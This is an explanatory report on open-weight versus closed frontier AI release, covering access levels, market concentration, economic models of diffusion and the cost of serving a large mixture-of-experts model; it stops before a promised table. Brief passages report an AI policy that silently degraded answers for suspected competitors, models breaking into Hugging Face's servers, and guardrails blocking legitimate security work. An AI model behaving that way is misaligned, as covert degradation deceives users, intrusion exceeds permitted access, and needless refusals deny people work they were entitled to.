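# Open and closed release of frontier AI models: does centralised deployment concentrate capability?

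## What open and closed release mean, and what it is to concentrate capability

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights using enormous amounts of text and computing power. The finished weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Suppliers measure and price inference in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

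Some developers put their models' weights on the internet for anyone to download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek among these open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own machines or those of cloud partners. Customers use these closed models through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive text back. Both groups of developers build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. In July 2026, 25 companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*.

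### From internal use to full open source

Between a secret model and a fully published one lie several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can reach the system (DeepMind's Gopher, at the time);
- staged release, where the developer lets a system out in steps and studies the effects in between, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months;
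- hosted access, where people type into a website or app that the developer runs (ChatGPT);
- API access, where customers build the model into their own software and can sometimes adapt it (GPT-3);
- downloadable, where anyone, or anyone the developer approves, can copy the weights while some other part, often the training data, stays private;
- fully open, where the developer publishes weights, data, code and documentation, as the more than 1,000 researchers behind the language model BLOOM did.

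A developer can move a model down this list but can hardly move it back up. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, first as a hosted service and then as weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for caution mainly because release is irreversible, since people can copy and share published weights indefinitely. Licences do little to change this. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

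With hosted and API access, the developer keeps control of the model. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), drawing on Kapoor and colleagues, lists what changes when the weights are released. More people can access the model, customise it more deeply, and adapt and run it on their own machines, while the developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts some of this as a benefit, because no provider can alter or retire the open-weight model a business has built on.

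"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", though people often use the words as if they meant the same. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the loose usage takes in everything from freely downloadable weights to full publication. In software, open source means that outsiders can inspect, rebuild and change the whole thing. Someone who has only a model's weights can run it and train it further, but can't rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Very few prominent models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an organisation that campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. (Lambert does give examples of fully open models, such as OLMo from the research institute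 Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron in between because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all.)

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He worries that if developers release models but keep secret how they made them, the world still depends on a handful of laboratories to make the next one. That seems right about who can build frontier models, but it matters less for who can run existing ones, since anyone with the hardware needs only the weights.

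### Published is not the same as usable

Hardware is a major limit on who can run a downloaded model. Solaiman observed in 2023 that ordinary computers were unlikely to support large models, so being allowed to download one did not mean being able to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) developed this observation into a framework. They call a component of an AI system available if its developer has released it, and accessible if a given person can use it in practice. They divide accessibility into three parts.

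Resourcing covers the chips and electricity needed to run the model, the cost of each answer, and the cost of adapting the model to a new task. Technical usability covers the software and skill needed to use the model, whether it has a chat window or an API, how long it takes to answer, and whether age or country restrictions exclude the user. Utility covers whether the model is useful to that person once it runs. A model that handles Swahili badly is of little use to a Swahili speaker, even if it is free to download.

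They then compared the two open-weight and two closed models that led a Stanford benchmark in early 2025. All four are now far behind the frontier and the prices are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. In the table, GPUs are the specialised chips that run most AI models, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | DeepSeek v3 (DeepSeek) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
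|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | downloadable | downloadable | closed | closed |
| GPUs needed to run it oneself | 8 at reduced numerical precision, 12 at full precision with the longest inputs | 8, of a larger type | not possible | not possible |
| Price of those GPUs | $200,000 to $300,000 | $256,000 | – | – |
| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
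| Who offers an API | third parties | developer and third parties | developer and third parties | developer and third parties |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accepts images | no | no | yes | yes |

Someone with a credit card but no hardware would have found the four models much alike. Llama from a third-party host (a company that runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells access) cost about as much as Claude from Anthropic. DeepSeek v3 was far cheaper than the rest, so openness alone did not determine the price. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models, which is true for these rows of the comparison. The comparison has no row for who can switch the model off, but they note elsewhere that an API provider can block a user at any time or change the underlying model without notice, whereas someone who hosts a model locally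 can keep the same version for as long as they like.

Their cost figures also help explain why so few people host a large model themselves. At the cheapest rate they found on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, eight rented GPUs cost $66 an hour, or $1,584 a day, whether or not they are in use. A short request to Llama (500 tokens in, 100 out) took about five seconds and so cost roughly nine cents, if the machine does nothing else in that time. At the hosts' listed price, the same request costs about 0.4 cents. Hosts can charge so little because they process many customers' requests at once on the same chips, which a lone user can't do.

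### Three levels of access

"Access" in this debate can mean at least three different things, and people who disagree about open weights are often talking about different ones.

Access to use means being able to send queries to a model that someone else runs and can withdraw. Everyone with a ChatGPT account has this kind of access.

Independent operation means being able to run and modify a model without the developer's consent. It requires the weights, some skill, and enough hardware to run at least one copy. A company can run DeepSeek v3 without DeepSeek's permission, but it needs a cloud provider's permission unless it owns the hardware.

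Operation at scale is the ability to run many copies of a model, or long computations with it, at once. One copy of a capable model might help a research group with its programming. Serving a country's hospitals, or running thousands of copies on one scientific problem, requires a data centre under any licence. A large corporation can get some of this ability through an API contract, but it depends entirely on the developer's willingness to keep supplying it.

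A closed chat service with a billion weekly users may be among the most widely spread technologies, measured by access to use. But one firm decides what the model will answer, what the service costs and who gets an account, and nobody outside that firm and its cloud partners can operate the model independently. The firm can also end access for all users at once by closing the service.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (each parameter is one weight). That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so it would need about seven times the memory at the same numerical precision. Anyone may download it, so it has no gatekeeper in the sense that the chat service does, but almost nobody has a machine that can load it. Most people who use such a model will therefore do so through a host. This gives them only access to use, but they have a choice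 of hosts, and no single company can withdraw the model everywhere.

Solaiman and colleagues mention one small model, Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, runs on a phone and scored close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Ordinary people can run a model of that capability independently. But the dispute is about frontier models, which have grown larger.

### Measuring concentration

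The simplest measure is market share. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers' share of US enterprises' production API use at roughly 88%. The article argues for open weights and was written by an employee of the AI company Reflection. Market share describes access to use, since it shows how few companies could cut off how many customers.

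Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. A monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000, so a closed chat service with no rival would score 10,000 even if it had a billion users. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market split 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600, slightly more than four equal firms. The department generally treats markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Three providers with 88% of a market between them would score at least about 2,580, even if they split that share evenly.

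The index depends heavily on which firms one counts. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* distinguishes a model's developer from the one or more providers that serve it. The leading developers of open-weight models are in the United States, China and France, while the largest offerings come from providers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore.

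Suppose that in a hypothetical market, one open-weight model handles 60% of all tokens through six hosts, each with 10% of the total, and a closed model handles the other 40% through its own developer.

- By developer, the index is 60² + 40² = 5,200.
- By the company that serves the model, it is 6 × 10² + 40² = 2,200.
- Suppose the closed developer and three of the hosts all rent from one hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest data centres and rent them out), and the other three hosts rent from another. By owner of the machines, the index is 70² + 30² = 5,800.

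Open weights have allowed competing hosts here, but the machines still belong to two owners. For operation at scale, the number of owners matters rather than the number of hosts.

Researchers use the open-closed lag to assess how good a model people could run if every developer cut them off, which none of these shares measures. They pick a level of performance and count the months between when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model matched it. As a measure of independent operation, the lag shows how far the capability that no developer can withdraw trails closed models, but not how many people have the hardware to use it.

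Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test and the date. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research institute Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while Mozilla gives about four months in September 2026. How much a lag matters also depends on how fast the best models improve. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months leaves them ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, the same lag would mean a factor of four.

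Would advanced AI capability be less concentrated if developers published the weights of frontier models? One answer is yes, because whoever holds closed weights decides who may use them. The other is that release matters much less than ownership of the data centres, because few people could run a frontier model even if they had the weights.

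## Arguments and economic models

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July, makes the fullest recent case for publishing weights. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft organised the letter, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that the signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

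### The openness argument

The letter is a piece of advocacy, but it contains an argument with fairly clear steps:

1. If advanced models are closed, a few providers control access to them.
2. Published weights let other organisations run a model on their own machines, and change it, without the developer's consent.
3. Enough organisations are able to do this.
4. The models they can run are good enough for the work they have.
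5. So open weights spread both the capability and the gains from it.

Nobody in this dispute denies that people who have the weights can use them without permission. Anthropic, which refused to sign, agreed in a 27 July post that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The disagreement is about the extent of these benefits.

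The signatories worry about both price and fragility if there are only a few providers. With few closed models, one breach or hidden fault can affect everybody, and outsiders may have no way to notice it. They also think customers will become locked in, and will lose what they have built on a model if they leave its provider.

They want organisations to keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and to run cheaper, specialised models for everything else. They don't argue that open-weight models match the best closed ones. On that view, the openness argument could hold for most everyday work but fail for the hardest tasks, where a closed developer's control over access matters most.

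The claim that enough organisations can run the weights gets the least support. The signatories name startups, established businesses, universities and public institutions as beneficiaries, but they also ask the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. That request makes sense only if many of them lack it now. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has the same problem. It lists "market deconcentration" among the benefits of release, but it also argues that, among criminals, the largest open-weight models mainly help the well-resourced, because serving and adapting such models takes a lot of compute and expertise. If so, among hospitals and universities, these models should also mainly help the well-resourced.

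Not every organisation has to own the machines if enough hosts compete to serve the same model. The signatories make this point, writing that open weights create rivalry among clouds, chip makers and application companies as well as among developers. In this version of the argument, most users would choose among competing hosts instead of running the model themselves.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks (which signed the letter), had made a related case three weeks earlier in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that this makes centralised access tempting. He objects that people then treat concentration as the safe choice and forget to count it as a danger. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's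 answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can reach the best systems only by joining a few secretive laboratories.

He proposes a shared research institution with frontier-scale compute, public and philanthropic money, and access to the best models. He agrees with the other side that the main obstacle is money. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, so he doesn't think openness alone is enough, and he expects even a well-funded commons to have less money than the largest private laboratories.

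### The compute argument

In the July post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". In August he made that need for compute central to his case, writing in a thread on X that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, for reasons unrelated to regulation.

He starts from scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to its performance. If more compute reliably gives a better model, whoever has the most compute can build the best one. Few organisations have much compute, and he thinks they are roughly the frontier laboratories "plus maybe hardware providers". Publishing the weights gives everyone the model but not the chips, so open weights "help some" but mostly shift the concentration towards chip owners.

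This argument is incomplete because scaling laws describe training. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has already paid for training, and a new user only has to pay for inference. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports the claim as covering both training and serving. That version holds if serving is expensive enough, but the scaling laws don't establish whether it is. The argument seems strong about who will build the next frontier model and who can run thousands of copies of an existing one, but it is weaker about an organisation that needs a single copy.

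The effect of release also depends on who owns the data centres, since that is where concentration moves. Release spreads control more widely if many independent cloud companies own the chips, but changes much less if the developers of the best closed models own most of them. Amodei expects something like the second case.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who have no closed model to sell, made an academic version of the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They examined models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power separately, and concluded that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI. They granted that it lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend existing models. As critics of the large technology companies, they warned that those companies use the language of openness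 to strengthen their own position. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts AI with computing in the 1970s. It argues that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, so the few parties who can afford them may capture all the value they produce.

### Baker, Sacks and LeCun

Amodei was answering the investor Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, another signatory of the letter. Baker had claimed on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, which Anthropic denies. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Baker then argued that if AI is dangerous, there are only two ways to deal with it. It can be left to a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread as widely as possible because it is too dangerous to concentrate. Baker prefers the second because,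 historically, trusting absolute power to be benevolent has rarely gone well.

David Sacks, until recently President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, whereas Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize", Kahn reports. Sacks thinks a federal body that tests models before release would create queues and hold American companies back while China imposed no such rule. He also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and turns it to its own benefit.

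Amodei says Baker presents a false choice, since institutions such as courts can restrain the powerful without handing power to a small group. He points out that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Kahn at least partly agrees with him on regulation. He writes that San Francisco's food rules probably favour large restaurant chains a little, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

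Baker and Sacks may be right that testing rules would entrench the leaders, but this doesn't answer the compute argument, because large data centres could still have very few owners even without AI regulation. Competition among hosts is a better reply, but it only works if the hosts don't all depend on the same data centre owners.

According to TechFeed, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI with the printing press and the internet, which made people more capable by giving them access to knowledge, and argued that a society needs AI systems with many different values for the same reason it needs many newspapers. The compute argument does little to weaken this case for diversity, because two groups can rent chips from the same company and still adapt their models to quite different values, and adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. But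 both groups need some developer to have published a good model to start from.

### Who gains commercially

Chip makers and cloud companies benefit from open-weight models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel can sell hardware to every organisation that runs its own. Amazon, CoreWeave and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI can rent out machines or sell access to models they didn't pay to train. All of these companies signed, as did Palantir, which had recently announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for US government agencies.

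Closed developers, by contrast, lose revenue when customers move to downloaded models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that they stand to benefit when officials scrutinise open weights more closely. In July Amodei called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. AI Central observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position, since chip controls and rules against distillation protect its investment in training. The chip controls would also cost Nvidia dearly. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had described the Chinese market as worth $50 billion.

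Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed. OpenAI and Google both sell closed frontier models, and both signed. Amodei's argument implies that companies like his own will hold too much power unless somebody constrains them. That claim is hard to explain by self-interest alone, although it makes open-weight rivals look like a poor remedy. These motives are a reason to check both arguments against evidence from people with less money at stake.

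### When training gets cheaper

Both arguments so far compare developers and users at one moment. Over time, the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why this need not favour small developers, even if they can afford next year what only the leaders can afford today.

In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *h*(*i*) operations of training compute, where *h* depends on the quality and price of the hardware. Those operations produce an AI model with performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on the quality of the training algorithms, so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Better chips raise *h* and better algorithms raise *a*, so the curve of performance against investment shifts over time.

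The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They call the rise in performance for a given investment the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift in the curve, so a small developer cannot get the first without the leader getting the second, provided both have the same access to the improvements.

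The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of nearly four a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that GPU computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these estimates imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

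If the cost of training falls threefold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years ($100 million divided by 3⁴, or 81). Many universities and medium-sized companies could pay that.

But a leader that still spends $100 million in the fourth year gets 81 times the effective compute it started with, counting better algorithms as extra chips. Leaders have also usually raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every six months since 2010. If that pace held for four more years, the leader would use 256 times as many operations. With cheaper hardware, those operations would cost about $6.4 billion, and better algorithms would multiply their effect by about 20.

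| Year | Cost of training the original model | Leader's effective compute, spending fixed at $100 million | Leader's effective compute, operations doubling every six months | Leader's spending in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 | 8.5 | $283 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 72 | $800 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 | 611 | $2.3 billion |
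| 4 | $1.2 million | 81 | 5,184 | $6.4 billion |

By the time the small developer has the original model, the leader has one trained with either 81 or 5,184 times as much effective compute. How much better the leader's model is depends on how performance scales with effective compute, which Pilz and colleagues deliberately leave open. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in effective compute cut a model's errors by a tenth, 81 times the compute would cut errors by about 18%, and 5,184 times would cut them by about 32%. Reductions of this size might not matter at all for summarising emails.

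Pilz and colleagues make the same qualification more generally. In many uses, better performance adds little past a certain point, so followers catch up. For example, programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. In direct competition, such as trading or litigation, a small advantage can win most of the reward. Whether an open-weight model is "good enough", as the signatories hope, therefore depends on whether its user is competing with someone who has a better model.

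The model also gives a rough estimate of lags. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 2.1 years to match what the leader has today, and one with two-thirds of the budget needs about 4.4 months. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models currently trail by 4.4 months. If their developers spend much less than two-thirds of what the leaders spent, something the economic model leaves out must be helping them, possibly distillation or published research. Amodei claims in the July post that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

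Releasing a model's weights widens access more than any fall in training costs. When a leading developer publishes its weights, others no longer have to pay for training, as Pilz and colleagues note, and the only remaining barrier is the cost of inference. Their model does not cover inference costs. The worked example also warrants caution. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that earlier estimates of algorithmic progress did not account for improvements that work better at some scales of compute than at others. If the best new methods mainly benefit very large training runs, costs fall more slowly for small developers than for the leaders, and assuming a threefold fall for everyone overstates the small developers' savings.

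### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Keeping a model closed delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a welfare model on this observation. A laboratory has an AI model that people can use for both attack and defence, and a social planner chooses among four policies: controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

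Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries have few of these options and mostly act when access is easy. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect systems.

In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries under controlled access find an adequate substitute at a random time with rate λ_S per year, and defenders do so with rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 for λ_S and 0.70 for λ_D, which give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. These rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model.

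The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is worth *q* to that group, immediate release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to its expected capability at that date. If *q* = 1 for every group, release adds about 0.50 to the defenders' expected capability at one year and 0.39 to that of the sophisticated adversaries. Defenders gain more because they were less likely to have found a substitute by then. Opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no substitutes, gain nearly 1.

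Release can instead help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. Adversaries can also gain more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

To rank the policies, Commey adds up the benefits of access over time, subtracts the harm, discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, and charges open release a one-off cost because nobody can recall the weights. Harm grows as adversaries pull ahead of defenders, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. In a simplified version there is often a single tipping point. Let θ be the net loss from releasing the model if adversaries had no other source at all, divided by the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. If θ lies between 0 and 1, open release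 beats controlled access once λ_S exceeds

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With θ at 0.5, the tipping point is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. With θ at 0.8, the tipping point is 1.4 a year, and adversaries would have to find a substitute within about eight and a half months on average for release to be better.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, keeping a domestic model closed takes nothing away from that state but deprives defenders of a tool. Control can then be justified only by the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it prevents. If the state has no substitute, control meaningfully delays its access to the capability. A strong foreign open-weight model therefore changes the case for withholding a domestic one, even if the domestic model has not changed.

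Which release option is best doesn't depend only on substitutes, though. Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in 25.3% of cases where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, with the share for controlled access ranging from 2.5% to 38.2%. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%. The percentages depend on the assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities, and anyone who wants to use the model has to measure its inputs first.

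Commey allows for a delay between the release of the weights and a group's ability to use them effectively. For a model as large as Kimi K3, this delay is the time it takes to find the hardware. Under the other baseline assumptions, immediate safeguarded release is better than giving defenders early access only if defenders can use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. A state agency with its own data centre may well be quicker than a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

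### Spread and benefit

Wider access to a capability does not necessarily make people better off, and the signatories and Amodei disagree about its effects most sharply over attack and defence. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more faults than one company can. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he argues, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to manufacture and distribute. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 because a commercial model's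 guardrails blocked their work. But Commey notes that even in cybersecurity, generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch. antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks because he expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, with a model nobody outside has seen. Whether wider access is beneficial probably depends on the field, and the same open-weight model can be helpful in one and dangerous in another.

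### What each argument predicts

The predictions of the openness and compute arguments differ most on hosting and least on quality, where both allow for some lag.

| Evidence | If the openness argument is right | If the compute argument is right |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | Many organisations can afford to run a capable open-weight model, or to pay one of several hosts | Only operators of large clusters can serve one cheaply, and small operators pay far more per token |
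| Open-closed lag | Short enough that open-weight models can do most work | Leaders keep a lead that matters as their compute grows, even if the lag in months stays short |
| Usage | Open-weight models take a substantial share and push prices down | Demanding and well-paid work stays with closed models |
| Hosting | Many independent hosts serve each model and none dominates | Hosts rent from a few owners, some of whom also build or back closed models |
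| Loss of access | People whom a developer cuts off soon switch to an open-weight model and keep most of what they had | They can switch only if someone with spare chips will serve them, and heavy users lose the most |

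## What it costs to run a frontier-scale open-weight model

The openness argument holds only if many organisations, or at least many competing hosts, can run a published model. If the compute argument is right, only operators of large clusters can do so cheaply. Kimi K3 is a good test of both. In its release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI describes the model as the first open one in its size class but concedes that it still trails the best closed models. Several groups have since published what it took to run it.

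### Many experts, few at work

A conventional "dense" model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters to produce each token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router picks a few small networks, the experts, to process each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which use experts. Each of those 92 has 896 experts for the router to choose from, plus two that process every token. Each token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

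*GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running these layers efficiently, describes how the router chooses experts. The router scores all 896 experts for the token, adds a separate correction to each score, and keeps the 16 experts with the highest totals. The scores before correction then determine how much each chosen expert's output counts.

K3 therefore does about a 27th of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same size would do. It doesn't save memory, though, because the next token may use a different 16 experts in every layer, so all the experts have to be in the chips' fast memory.

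### Fitting the weights

Moonshot publishes K3 in a format with 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding the weights alone would require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in older data centres.

The real file is bigger, at 1.56 terabytes by the count of Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, and needs 20 of these chips. Moonshot's published dimensions account for the difference. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million weights in all. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion weights, 97% of the model. The format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the experts to 1.45 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page on the research firm's benchmark site, lists the parts that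 Moonshot left uncompressed, including the attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier ones) and the shared experts. The uncompressed parts hold roughly 56 billion weights, which at 16 bits each add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of 1.56.

Serving a model requires working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights. Hyperstack spread K3 over 32 GPUs. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes running it on 16 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its developers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, on which the model "can barely fit", or 16 of the slightly older B200s. Dell lists a single server with B300 chips as compatible, so an organisation can buy one machine and run K3 on it.

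The minimum hardware requirement is rising, however. Moonshot's earlier K2 Thinking model fitted on one server with eight H200s, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, while K3 needs two such servers. Moonshot says its models set the record for open-model size in nine of the twelve months before K3's release. Hardware bought to run last year's best open-weight model may therefore be unable to load this year's.

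An organisation can also rent chips instead of buying them. Solaiman and colleagues found in 2025 that Hugging Face charged $66 an hour for eight GPUs, or $8.25 per chip-hour. At that rate, a cluster of 32 chips costs $264 an hour, or about $190,000 for a 30-day month. This is only a guide, because rental prices differ widely between suppliers and over time. At a quarter of the rate, the same cluster would cost about $47,500 a month. A university department or medium-sized company that badly wanted its own copy of the model could afford either sum, but whether the money is well spent depends on how much work the cluster does.

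### Why a lone user wastes the hardware

To produce one token, the chips have to read from memory every weight used in the calculation. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so with one user the processors spend most of their time waiting. If 100 users each need a token at the same moment, the chips can read the weights once and apply them to all 100 tokens. Engineers call this batching, and it is why the hosts' prices are low.

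In a dense model, every token uses the same weights, so even two users share all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, two users' tokens mostly go to different experts, so they share fewer weights and the host needs to batch tokens from more users. If each token uses 16 of 896 experts, a batch needs 56 tokens for each expert to process one on average (56 × 16 = 896). Even then, if the router chose experts at random, about a third of the experts in a layer would receive no tokens, while others would receive two or three.

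The next table extends this calculation, assuming random choices, 16-bit storage for everything outside the experts, and one read of each weight per pass.

| Tokens processed together | Experts in use per layer, of 896 | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 38 GB |
| 56 | 569 | 18 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1.5 GB |

The table gives a rough idea of the advantage of a large host, though real routers don't choose experts at random and reading weights is only part of the cost. A host with a thousand tokens in each pass reads about a ninetieth as much per token as someone working alone, and the amount keeps falling long after the 56-token mark.

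On eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM ran K3 at 111 tokens a second for a single user. Using 16 chips raised this only to 118, because splitting the work among more chips requires more communication between them. Speculative decoding gave a larger gain, raising the speed on eight chips to 331 tokens a second. In this method, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them as a batch in one pass. It helps more when the text is predictable. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in programming and 2.6 in creative writing.

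vLLM reports more than 2,000 "TPGS", presumably tokens per GPU per second, when serving many users at once. The table below converts these speeds into costs at the Hugging Face rate and at a quarter of that rate, assuming the machines are never idle.

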